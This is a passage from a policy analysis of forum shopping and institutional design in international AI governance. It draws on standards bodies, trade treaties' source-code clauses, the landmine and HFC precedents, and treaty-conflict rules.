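All of this depends on users knowing how strict each certifier is. If they see only a "safety tested" seal, a sponsor loses no credibility by picking the most lenient certifier, so every sponsor has a reason to do so. Once they all do, the seal carries no information and the average value of *b* is 0. With *a* at -0.2, users who realize this will refuse every product, including the excellent ones, and the rest will lose 0.2 on average. This is a realistic danger in AI, where standards bodies have no agreed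 definition of "safety" and a hospital buying diagnostic software is unlikely to compare test methods line by line.

The discipline also fails when the harm falls on third parties. An employer who buys hiring software cares whether it finds good workers, but the applicants it wrongly rejects suffer much of the harm from its errors. Suppose each adopted product harms outsiders by 0.3. The employer's calculation does not change, so with *a* at -0.2 the sponsor still uses the threshold of -0.6, and 80% of products get through. Employers break even on average, but outsiders are worse off. The same problem arises with a model that helps criminals attack computer networks, because the victims may not be customers of the company that made it.

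### Evidence from technical standards bodies

In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (2006; journal version 2007), Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested the model on 59 bodies that write standards, mostly for computing, electronics and telecommunications. Sponsors in these fields often own patents that every user of a standard will need. A body can require them to license those patents free of charge or on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, which allow a fee.

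Each body received a score from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority and having been founded after 1995. A second score measured the concessions the body demanded, such as free licences or an agreement to accept binding dispute resolution. The two scores had a correlation of -0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to demand less. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others.

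One objection is that bodies run for users would make tougher demands whether or not sponsors shopped around. Chiao and colleagues worked out what should happen when sponsors have few bodies to choose from. A friendly body might then have to demand large concessions, because its approval alone would not sell a weak product, and a strict body might ask for little in order to attract strong products. The link between friendliness and concessions should therefore be looser where there are few rivals. The data fitted this prediction, with a much tighter link in fields that had more than the median number of competing bodies (between 13 and 14).

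The evidence has gaps. No complete list of standards bodies existed, so the researchers found them by following one list to the next, and they could include only surviving bodies. Just 9% of the sample, about five organisations, had a dispute-resolution mechanism. The model also allows a sponsor only one application, whereas a real sponsor can try again after a refusal. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) examines transparency in certification. A regulator worried about repeat attempts could require certifiers to publish their refusals.

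More importantly, the study measured the bodies' rules, not how users fared under them. The users were also unusually well informed, since many were technology companies with patent lawyers, but even they could miss a patent. In 1992 a computer industry association approved a design for faster graphics after its members certified that they knew of no patents it would infringe. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, manufacturers had sold 1.4 million computers using the design before Dell, a member, began telling others they were infringing its patent. Dell agreed in 1995 not to enforce it. The users could not demand a concession on a patent they had not heard of, so they needed a public authority to protect them.

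### Precedent in trade disputes

Some forum shoppers care more about how a case will affect later ones than about winning it. Members of a regional trade agreement can often take a complaint to the agreement's own panel or to the WTO. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that they choose partly based on where the precedent will be most useful. A regional ruling affects the complainant's relations with a few partners, while a WTO ruling affects its relations with all members. A government may also choose not to file a complaint, to avoid setting a precedent.

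For example, a country may want to challenge a neighbour's testing rules for imported medical AI while running similar tests of its own. Winning at the WTO would give every other member an argument against the country's own tests, while winning before a regional panel would give that argument to only a few partners. The country therefore has a reason to choose the regional panel even if it expects the same ruling from either. A country with no such tests and many export markets would prefer the WTO.

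Busch examined two North American disputes. Mexico used the North American Free Trade Agreement to challenge American restrictions on its brooms, and the United States used the WTO to challenge Canada's treatment of foreign magazines.

Forum shopping can harm countries outside the dispute by depriving them of a wider precedent they could have relied on. This harm is easy to miss because the complainant may win, the defendant may comply, and the ruling may be as strict as any other venue would have given. An exclusive-forum clause would remove the choice of venue, but it would also prevent some complaints, because a government that cannot limit the precedent may decide not to file. Anyone assessing a dispute over AI rules should therefore consider which countries can use the ruling afterwards, as well as who won.

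### Intellectual property in the trade regime

When developed countries moved intellectual property from UN bodies such as WIPO into the trade regime, they wanted stricter rules. Unlike WIPO, the trade regime could authorise trade sanctions against a country that broke the rules, and it let negotiators link patents to other subjects. A government that wanted better access to foreign markets for its crops or textiles had to accept the whole package, including the TRIPS agreement of 1994. TRIPS required WTO members to offer patents lasting at least 20 years in all fields of technology, including medicines, though the poorest members got more time to comply.

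Checking only for weaker rules would miss this case. The agreement probably hurt patients and governments in countries that had previously allowed cheap copies of patented drugs. Its defenders reply that companies would develop fewer medicines without patents, so future patients benefit. Even if they are right, the change of venue affected who could bargain over that trade-off. By the end, developing countries could not refuse the patent rules without also giving up the trade benefits.

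They responded with regime-shifting of their own, which the legal scholar Laurence Helfer analysed in a 2004 article. They and their allies used the World Health Organization and bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources and human rights. The statements they collected helped them when they returned to the WTO. In 2001 WTO members declared at Doha that the patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. In 2003 they agreed to let countries that could not make their own medicines import copies produced under a compulsory licence, a government's permission to make a patented product without the owner's consent.

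Progress on biodiversity took much longer. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised countries' rights over the genetic resources in their territory, such as plants used to make drugs. WIPO's members did not adopt a treaty requiring patent applicants to disclose the origin of such resources until 2024. A powerful state can move an issue to a venue that can enforce the result, while weaker states may have to collect supporting statements in several venues and then return to bargain.

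Some forum shopping may not have been strategic. In *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime*, De Bièvre and Thomann (2010) give the specialisation of government agencies as one of three explanations for it. A health ministry may raise drug patents at the World Health Organization simply because that is the organisation it knows, while the same government's trade ministry defends the opposite position at the World Trade Organization.

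### Landmines and autonomous weapons

The landmine ban is the best-known case of a useful change of venue. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, and when its members revised its mine rules in 1996, they restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban separately and sign it by the end of the following year. The final talks in Oslo allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so the United States could not block agreement on its own to get the exceptions it wanted, including one for the Korean peninsula. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

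The move left existing protection in place, because states that stayed outside the ban still had to obey the 1996 restrictions if they had accepted them. Members of the new treaty destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines almost stopped.

The treaty's supporters got a strict rule but fewer members. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the treaty had no measures against non-parties to press them to join. Their absence mattered more once members felt threatened by a state outside the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the danger from Russia.

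Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, have long considered the Ottawa example. Formal expert talks under the Convention began in 2017, and the consensus rule again allowed any participant to hold up an agreement. Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4. A year later it voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025 and were open to all UN members, including the roughly one third that had not joined the Convention.

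Supporters kept working in Geneva, where the Convention's members meet, while using New York to build pressure. Russia and some other opponents argued that the Convention was the proper forum. They had a reasonable argument about expertise, since diplomats and military specialists had discussed the subject there for years. But a state that wants no treaty also has good reason to prefer a venue where it holds a veto.

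The expert group was due to hold its final session in September 2026, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked states in 2023 to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. On 24 November 2026, he was still urging them to start negotiations, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). By then, the second venue had produced large majorities and wider participation, but no treaty.

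It is too early to call the move a failure, because a majority willing to negotiate alone could still follow the Ottawa route. Those states would face a harder problem than the landmine campaign did. Mines are simple and widely held, so a ban could achieve a lot through the states that accepted it, but the most advanced autonomous weapons depend on technology concentrated in a few countries. A treaty without those countries would leave out much of what it was meant to control. The second track could also do harm if governments used it as an excuse to stop compromising in Geneva.

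### A test for harmful moves

A designer can put five questions to any change of venue, including a threatened one.

1. **What would the old venue have done?** If it was about to adopt or enforce a useful rule, the move has a cost. If a veto had blocked it for years, little is lost by going elsewhere.
2. **Does the old rule still apply?** The 1996 restrictions on landmines survived the Ottawa treaty. A company that moves an activity abroad may leave the old rule behind altogether.
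3. **Who bears the cost, and did they have a say?** Users can protect themselves only if they know how strict a venue is and will suffer from a bad choice. Job applicants, victims of cyberattacks and citizens who lose a transparency condition are not in that position.
4. **Does the new rule reach the actors who cause the problem?** A strict treaty may achieve less than a modest one if the states that matter stay outside.
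5. **Who else could have made the same move?** A state with a large market can take its market with it, while a poor state may only be able to reach forums that cannot enforce anything. A large AI developer can build abroad more easily than a small one, and the people affected by its products cannot change regulator at all.

The answers will sometimes conflict, and there is no formula for combining them. The third question should usually count most, because an actor that can shift the harm onto people without a say has little reason to stop. The fifth is especially important for choosing a remedy. If only the strongest actors can switch forums, preventing them from doing so helps everyone else. But if weaker actors switch too, as they did over medicines, a central body that prevented it would have to give them another way to challenge a rule.

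Canada and France seem to have done little harm by moving their AI panel from the G7 to the OECD. The United States had already blocked the panel in the G7, no existing rule lapsed, and the move did not obviously hurt outsiders. Any harm came from the United States using an outside option to narrow the new body's role, and how much harm that did depends on whether a stronger panel would have achieved anything.

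If a developer switches to a lenient certifier to avoid a demanding safety test, the switch would be judged harmful if the test was useful. The product skips a test that the first certifier was ready to apply, and people who never bought the product may bear the risk. Another developer might have a good reason to make the same switch, for example because the first certifier's test was obsolete or a competitor controlled it. A central body would have to examine the tests to tell the two developers apart.

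## Choosing which AI issues to bring under one body

A central body can examine tests and reconcile rules only within its scope. If its mandate covers safety testing but not trade, its members may agree on a sound inspection rule and then find that a trade treaty forbids them to apply it. A wider scope reduces that risk but gives the body more rules to reconcile. Five issues make ten pairs whose rules could clash, and twenty make 190.

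### Three possible scopes

A body covering all AI, from weapons to hiring software, would avoid disputes over whether a new product fell within its mandate. But it would overlap with almost every organisation that already handles AI in its own field, including those for aviation, shipping, labour and telecommunications. It would also take over decisions that governments are reluctant to give up. CERRE lists industrial policy, national security and digital sovereignty among the aims of AI policy, alongside safety and fundamental rights, and notes that these aims are not all compatible.

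The second option is a body for a set of linked, high-risk issues. Cihon and colleagues suggest that it cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons, other advanced military uses, and machines that could outperform human workers at every task. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers a similar choice for the summits that began at Bletchley in 2023. The paper proposes keeping the safety of advanced AI as the core track, mainly for the countries and companies that develop such systems. It questions whether all the wider issues need coordinated action at that level.

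The third option is to govern an input that many uses share, such as computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes how this could work. Each country would regulate its most advanced developers, for instance by requiring risk assessments and reports on how data centres are used. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would certify each country's regulatory system. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

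Chips are easier to count than software, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. But a rule on chips affects weather forecasters and hospitals as well as the developers it is aimed at, and it does not stop a small hiring program from treating applicants unfairly. The comparison with nuclear inspection also has limits. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), many writers think it would be inappropriate to copy any single existing institution, and some note that governments do not share the kind of agreement about AI's risks that they had about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima.

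### Is AI one policy area?

Some critics oppose a single body because they see AI as a collection of different technologies whose risks vary by application and industry. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian, while a credit-scoring program can wrongly refuse a loan. Expertise in inspecting one would be of little use in inspecting the other.

Cihon and colleagues call this objection important but "not entirely convincing". They reply that the environment and energy are also hard to define, yet many countries have a ministry for each, and definitions have not featured much in debates about centralising those fields.

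The reply shows that an institution can manage with a fuzzy boundary. It is weaker evidence that an international one would work, because a cabinet or prime minister can settle a dispute between two ministries, but no one has that authority over states. The environment is also an awkward example because Cihon and colleagues use it to illustrate fragmentation.

The same general-purpose model may now summarise medical records, write software and help to plan a military operation. If each use had its own regulator, they would all have to examine the same model, and a change that one ordered would affect the others. The objection is therefore strong against a body for all AI but weaker against one that covers only the issues where regulators would overlap in this way.

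### A criterion for joining issues

Two AI issues belong under one body when a rule on one changes the effect of a rule on the other. A rule that film studios must label synthetic actors has the same effect whether or not governments ban autonomous mines, so one body doesn't need to handle both issues just because they involve AI.

When rules affect each other, it matters whether the effect is helpful or harmful. Suppose a privacy body is considering a rule that would benefit the people it protects by 5 but harm safety inspectors by 8, because it would destroy records they need. If the privacy body considers only its own field, it will adopt the rule. A body responsible for both fields would see a net harm of 3 and look for another solution.

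Now suppose the same rule helps the inspectors by 3. The privacy body will still adopt it, and so would a joint body, so joining the two changes nothing. In *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation*, Johnson and Urpelainen (2012) argue that harmful effects of this kind, which they call negative spillovers, encourage states to integrate regimes, while helpful ones, or positive spillovers, do not.

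An exception arises if the rule harms the privacy body's own field by 2 but helps the inspectors' field by 8. The privacy body will then reject it, even though the two fields together would gain 6. Positive spillovers are therefore a reason for a joint body when neither side would act alone.

Governments may also combine unrelated issues to get a deal, as they did when developing countries accepted patent rules in return for better access to markets. That can be a good reason to negotiate the issues together, but once the negotiation is over, the body has nothing to coordinate between them.

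### Building an interaction table

A designer can apply the criterion by listing the issues and checking every pair. The first step is to write down one concrete rule for each issue, because "safety" and "trade" are too vague to conflict. The example below uses these five:

- Frontier model safety: a regulator inspects the most capable models before release.
- Trade: governments may not demand source code as a condition of sale or block data from crossing borders.
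- Military use: a human must authorise every attack.
- Data protection: companies must delete personal data when they no longer need it, and may send it abroad only if it stays protected.
- Access for poorer countries: members with large data centres must give researchers in poorer countries some computing time.

The designer should next ask how each rule in a pair affects the other: whether it makes the other harder to carry out (conflicting), makes it easier (reinforcing) or leaves it unchanged (independent). The designer should also give a reason that identifies who would have to act differently.

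| Pair | Relationship | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and trade | Conflicting | An inspector may need code that the trade rule stops the government from demanding. |
| Safety and military use | Conflicting | Inspectors would need to examine models that armed forces also use and want to keep secret. |
| Safety and data protection | Conflicting | Inspectors want developers to keep training data that the privacy rule tells them to delete. |
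| Safety and access | Conflicting | Researchers could not use a powerful model until inspectors had cleared it, even if they had computing time. |
| Trade and military use | Independent | Trade agreements usually exempt security measures, so armed forces can follow the weapons rule without changing them. |
| Trade and data protection | Conflicting | A government that stops companies from sending personal data to a country with weak privacy law is blocking a data flow. |
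| Trade and access | Reinforcing | A researcher in Nairobi can use a data centre in Finland only if the data can cross borders. |
| Military use and data protection | Independent | A company handles its customers' records in the same way whoever authorises an attack. |
| Military use and access | Independent | Giving crop scientists computing time does not change who authorises an attack. |
| Data protection and access | Reinforcing | A hospital is more willing to process patients' records on a foreign computer if the law protects them there. |

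Some pairs of issues affect each other in more than one way. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars restrictions on business data flows, except those needed for a legitimate public policy objective. It also requires each member to have a law protecting personal information. The designer should record both effects and classify the pair by the effect that would need a decision.

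The marks also depend on the chosen rules. If safety relied on chip controls instead of inspections, it would conflict more sharply with access for countries that could not get a certificate. For countries that could, the promise of chips would make access and safety reinforce each other. Export controls on chips with military uses would turn "trade and military use" into a conflict. Repeating the exercise with a second set of rules would show which marks stay the same.

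Half of the pairs in this example conflict, which is probably a larger share than in practice. Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, evaluated 163 interactions involving environmental institutions and found that most produced synergy. Only about a quarter led to clear disruption, usually as an unintended side effect. They suspect that earlier case studies had focused on conflicts because these are more politically prominent. Someone filling in a table for AI could easily make the same mistake, so people who work in each field should be able to challenge the marks.

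Four of the five conflicts involve safety, and the other involves trade and data protection. A sensible first scope would therefore be frontier safety and the parts of trade and privacy law that determine what inspectors may see and keep. The body would cover access only where safety rules delay or restrict it. The case for including military use is weaker than it appears in the table, because its one serious conflict is with safety and powerful states may refuse to join a body that inspects their armed forces.

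### Source code and the inspection of AI systems

The conflict between safety and trade already exists in law. Companies treat source code, the text programmers write to create software, as a trade secret because they fear that a government could demand it and pass it to a local competitor. Trade negotiators responded with clauses that forbid such demands. Global Affairs Canada's *What does the CPTPP mean for electronic commerce?* lists this protection among the rules that will help businesses of all sizes.

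The USMCA clause is Article 19.16 of the treaty, which Global Affairs Canada publishes under its Canadian name, the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. No member may require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code" owned by a person of another member "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code. Regulators and courts may still obtain code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

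Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, contains a similar ban. As Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* shows, members may not require "the transfer of, or access to, source code of software" from another member. But the ban covers only "mass-market software" and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Companies can still agree to hand over code in a commercial contract, governments can require code to be changed to comply with the law, and patent procedures are unaffected. The article has no equivalent of the USMCA exception for regulators. IP-Watch (2015) published the same core wording from the draft of the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, so negotiators settled it years before governments began writing laws for general-purpose AI.

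The EU's AI Act lets market authorities obtain the source code of a high-risk AI system if they need it to check compliance and if documents and tests have proved insufficient. For some systems, an outside certifier can also ask to examine the trained model before the system goes on sale. These provisions don't breach either trade agreement because the EU belongs to neither. Similar or stricter rules could conflict with the agreements if adopted by a country such as Canada, which belongs to both.

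| What the government requires | Under the USMCA | Under the CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of what a system does, without its code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Code for an investigation of one product | Allowed, with safeguards | Unclear, because regulators have no express exception |
| Code from every developer before sale | Disputed | Not allowed for mass-market software outside critical infrastructure, unless a general exception applies |
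| Code for an independent auditor before sale | Not allowed, unless the regulator obtains the code or a general exception applies | Same as the row above |
| The numerical weights of a trained model | Unclear | Unclear |

The dispute in the third row is over the word "specific". *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that regulators cannot see code until they have opened a specific investigation, by which time the harm may have occurred. They may also need the code to establish grounds for investigating. This is a problem for a system meant to catch dangerous models before release. But the exception also lists inspections and examinations, and a government could argue that a scheduled examination of a named model is specific enough.

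The government could also invoke the general exceptions, which cover, for example, measures needed to protect human life or health. But it would have to show that it needed the code and could not have relied on a less restrictive measure such as behavioural testing. A cautious legislature might drop the requirement rather than risk a dispute. The trade clause would then weaken the safety rule without anyone bringing a case, much as WTO rules made environmental negotiators wary of trade measures.

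The status of model weights could matter more than that of source code. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and most of what a large model can do depends on them. They are not source code in the usual sense, and it is unclear whether they fall under the USMCA's definition of an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps".

Whether the clauses protect a company also depends on its nationality. Canada could demand code from a Chinese developer, which neither agreement protects, but it could not demand code from an American developer on the same terms. Exceptions vary between agreements. For example, the source-code article in the Australia–United Kingdom agreement, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), does not apply to information held by or for a government.

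### The missing clause in the WTO agreement

A similar clause could have become part of a much larger agreement. In 2017 the United States pressed for talks on electronic commerce among willing WTO members, and later proposed protection for source code. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for that proposal and for rules on free data flows, saying it needed room to regulate at home. The journalist D. Ravi Kanth reports that the administration had both provisions removed from the draft.

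The source-code clause could still be brought back after its removal. In March 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which were running the talks, issued a text showing where they thought agreement was most likely. They specified that the text did not represent "the dropping of any proposals" from the earlier draft (WTO, 2024). But the agreement that participants finished that July did not include the clause.

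The participants then tried to make the agreement part of WTO law, which requires consensus. They sought consensus in February and December 2025 but failed to get it, according to the declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 28 March 2026, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to apply the agreement among themselves, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The United States did not join, and Kanth reports that its objections included the exceptions for security and personal data.

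The agreement covers subjects including electronic payments, consumer protection and data protection, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Its participants also promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That promise became more important on 30 March, when a WTO-wide ban on such duties lapsed for the first time since 1998.

The e-commerce agreement's legal position remains contested. In July 2026 the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning its status at the WTO, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In June, Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026) reported that participants were aiming for entry into force by mid-2027. There were 67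 participants by October. Switzerland, one of the participants, is holding a government consultation on the agreement until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026).

Leaving out the clause kept the conflict from spreading to dozens more countries, but it didn't change the agreements that already had such a clause. Those agreements may be changed separately. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* mentions a possible side letter on source code and model weights, but reports no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal in published government texts. PECC (2025), a report on upgrading the CPTPP's digital rules, recommends using the WTO text as a baseline and adding AI governance. Since members could go beyond the baseline, the CPTPP's ban on demanding source code could remain.

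The USMCA and CPTPP members could end up with different rules for the same inspection. A central body could prevent this if its scope included inspectors' access to AI systems. It could set a standard for when inspectors may see code or weights and how they must protect that material, and trade agreements could then refer to that standard.

### Hydrofluorocarbons in the ozone and climate treaties

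A conflict that falls between two regimes can last a long time, as the history of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) shows. Manufacturers adopted these refrigerants under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but many HFCs trap thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 included HFCs among its greenhouse gases, but it set limits only for developed countries. Those limits applied to the gases' combined emissions, so a country could meet its target by cutting carbon dioxide while its use of HFCs grew. The ozone treaty could restrict production of a particular chemical and had a fund to help developing countries switch, but it did not cover HFCs because they do not damage ozone.

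The climate regime also created a problem for the ozone regime. Factories that made HCFC-22, a refrigerant that harms the ozone layer, released HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, as a by-product. Under Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23. Each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits, so a factory had a reason to keep making HCFC-22 even as the Montreal Protocol was phasing it out. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. The EU stopped accepting these credits in its carbon market in 2013.

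In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the ozone treaty to reduce HFCs, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. China, India and other countries resisted, arguing that HFCs belonged in the climate talks. The climate regime placed fewer obligations on developing countries, so the choice of venue also affected who would have to cut HFCs. *Building an Effective Climate Regime* describes this choice as one of the key dilemmas for American climate negotiators.

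In Kigali in October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol finally agreed to amend it to reduce HFCs (Cihon and colleagues give the year as 2015). The amendment took effect in 2019, when developed countries had to start cutting. Most developing countries had until 2024 to freeze consumption, and India and several others have until 2028. The last scheduled reductions are in 2047, 60 years after the original protocol.

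Seven years passed between the first proposal and the amendment. HFC emissions rose by roughly a quarter between 2012 and 2016, to the equivalent of almost 0.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Companies also kept selling equipment that would leak the gases for years, and each year of delay added to the stock that owners would later have to replace. An agreement in 2009 would not have prevented all of this, because cuts take time to phase in.

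The case also supports Gehring and Oberthür's warning against looking only for conflicts. Some of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol eliminated were powerful greenhouse gases, so eliminating them helped the climate, but the substitutes harmed it. A designer who gave "ozone and climate" a single mark would have missed one of these effects.

Governments responded to the problem by extending the ozone treaty to cover one group of chemicals, because it already had suitable controls and a fund. They kept the two treaties separate and left the rest of climate policy where it was. Trade and environmental institutions have adjusted to each other in a similar way. Gehring and Oberthür report that more than twenty environmental treaties included trade measures despite WTO rules, and that by 2008 no dispute over carrying out such a treaty had reached the WTO's dispute-settlement system. Negotiators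 had learned to design the measures to fit those rules, for example by not discriminating against non-members.

A conflict in the table is therefore a reason to consider joint authority, but sometimes a clause that sets which treaty prevails will be enough. Where it isn't, the body can take over the disputed part of an issue and leave the rest to existing institutions. In the source-code case, the disputed part is inspectors' access to AI systems, and the WTO could keep its authority over tariffs and other digital trade.

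## Settling which rule prevails and where disputes go

A central body that takes over only the disputed part of an issue will still share that issue with older institutions. Its members need to know which rule to follow when two treaties conflict, and which court or panel can settle the dispute.

In an invented example, a new AI treaty requires its members to make developers keep safety-test records on servers in each country where they sell, so that inspectors can seize the records. Article 14.13 of the CPTPP forbids its members from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business, with an exception for legitimate public policy objectives. Canada and Japan have joined both treaties, while Singapore has joined only the CPTPP.

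### What treaty law does by default

If neither treaty deals with the conflict, governments use the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and apply treaties. Under Article 30, the later of two treaties on the same subject prevails between states that have joined both. If one state has joined both and the other only one, the treaty they share applies. Canada and Japan would therefore follow the AI treaty with each other, while Canada and Singapore would still follow the CPTPP.

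Singapore never agreed to the AI treaty, and under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. Without that principle, any two governments could cancel a promise to a third by signing a new treaty between themselves.

If Canada applies the server rule to Singaporean developers, it may breach the CPTPP. If it exempts them, it breaches the AI treaty and gives Japanese developers a reason to move their business to Singapore. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, concluded in 2006 that no general rule determines which of two incompatible treaties a state should carry out. Canada would have to choose one treaty and answer to the parties to the other.

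The default rule requires no negotiation, and careful interpretation can sometimes remove the conflict. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of other relevant rules that apply between the parties. A panel could use the AI treaty to decide what counts as a "legitimate public policy objective" under the CPTPP, and find that Canada had breached neither treaty.

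But Canada could not rely on this. In 2003 the United States complained to the WTO about the EU's slow approval of genetically modified crops, and the EU pointed to a UN treaty on the subject that the United States had not joined. In its 2006 report, the panel reasoned that it only had to consider treaties binding all WTO members. *ILC Report on “Fragmentation” is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006) reports that the Commission openly disagreed with this reasoning. If other panels follow the panel's reasoning, they could disregard any AI treaty that not every WTO member has joined.

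It can also be unclear whether the later-treaty rule applies. An AI safety treaty and a trade treaty may not deal with "the same subject-matter", and the United Nations commission thought that dates are weak evidence of which treaty takes priority when the treaties belong to different regimes. The dates themselves can be uncertain because, as Eckersley (2003) points out in *The WTO and Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, trade and environmental agreements keep changing. If CPTPP members revised their digital rules a year after the AI treaty took effect, each side could argue that its preferred text was the later one.

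### Conflict clauses

States can replace the default with a conflict clause, which specifies which treaty prevails. The best known, Article 103 of the UN Charter, places members' Charter obligations, including binding Security Council decisions, above their obligations under any other agreement. Article 103 binds almost every state because almost all of them belong to the UN, but an AI treaty would start with far fewer members.

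The Commission advised making conflict clauses clear, aiming them at specific provisions and linking them to a way of settling disputes. Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was a clause of this kind. It named several environmental treaties, including those on endangered species, the ozone layer and hazardous waste, and gave their trade obligations priority over NAFTA. A government with several equally effective ways to comply with those treaties had to choose the one that conflicted least with NAFTA.

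The clause giving certain other treaties priority over NAFTA was in NAFTA itself, so every government that could have complained under NAFTA had already accepted it. If Canada and Japan joined the AI treaty but Singapore did not, a priority clause in that treaty would settle which agreement prevails between Canada and Japan but leave Singapore's rights under the CPTPP intact. To cover Singapore as well, the CPTPP's members would have to add a similar clause to the CPTPP.

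Governments that benefit from the older treaty have little reason to do this. In 1995 a WTO committee began discussing how trade rules should treat measures taken under environmental treaties. Eckersley recounts that a minority led by the EU wanted clear exemptions, but most members opposed any compromise of the trade rules. Ministers authorised negotiations in 2001, but limited them to trade between governments that had joined the relevant environmental treaty. This left out disputes with governments outside the treaty, which were among the most likely to arise.

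Negotiators who cannot agree on a clear clause sometimes write an ambiguous one. The preamble of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the UN treaty on genetically modified organisms at issue in the crop dispute, states that the protocol does not change parties' rights under existing agreements. The next line adds that this does not make the protocol subordinate to those agreements. Exporters can quote the first line and importers the second. The wording helped governments finish the treaty, but it gives a tribunal almost no guidance.

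### Adopting another institution's rules

Negotiators can avoid some conflicts through adoption by reference, which means building one institution's rules into another's treaty. Developed countries used this method when they moved intellectual property into the trade regime. The TRIPS agreement requires WTO members to comply with most of the Paris Convention on patents and trade marks and the Berne Convention on copyright, even if they never joined either. Governments could then enforce those older rules with trade sanctions. TRIPS refers to the 1967 text of the Paris Convention and the 1971 text of the Berne Convention, so later amendments do not bind WTO members automatically.

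The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has a looser link to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies set up to write food standards. Codex standards are voluntary, but a government rule that follows one is presumed to comply with the WTO agreement, and a government that wants more protection needs a scientific justification. The same applies to standards that Codex adopts in future.

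This mattered in a dispute over beef. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, including imports. In July 1995 Codex voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards that allowed the use of five of the hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO the following year, and in 1997 a panel found that the EU had wrongly departed from the standards.

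The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, was more lenient in 1998. It held that governments may choose a higher level of protection than Codex standards provide and that a complainant has to make the initial case against them. The EU still lost, because it had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. In 1999 arbitrators allowed the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on trade worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada on C$11.3 million. The EU kept the ban but agreed in 2009 to admit more hormone-free American beef.

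The Codex standards strengthened the complaint, but the EU lost because it had not met its duty to assess risks. It also lost on a sixth hormone, for which Codex had no standard. Still, a voluntary text adopted by a narrow vote had become evidence in a case about trade sanctions, which gave governments a new reason to fight over what Codex adopted.

AI standards could acquire similar force. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are the main bodies that write them, often jointly. Another WTO agreement, on technical barriers to trade, already requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. It does not name ISO and IEC as the source of those standards, and it is unclear whether the agreement covers software sold as an online service.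 A central AI body could go further by naming a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how organisations manage AI, and presuming that a government which requires it has met its treaty obligations.

This would spare the body from writing technical rules from scratch and let companies use one set of procedures in many countries. It would also give the companies that help write standards a large say in what the treaty requires. A company that wanted weaker rules could try to get a lenient standard through the committee instead of looking for a lenient country.

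The EU already faces this problem with the European bodies that write standards for its AI Act and coordinate with ISO and IEC. Hennessy and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, found that the EU had taken the exceptional step of joining working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. The EU has a legal relationship with the European bodies and can fund or stop funding them, but a new AI body would have less influence over ISO and IEC.

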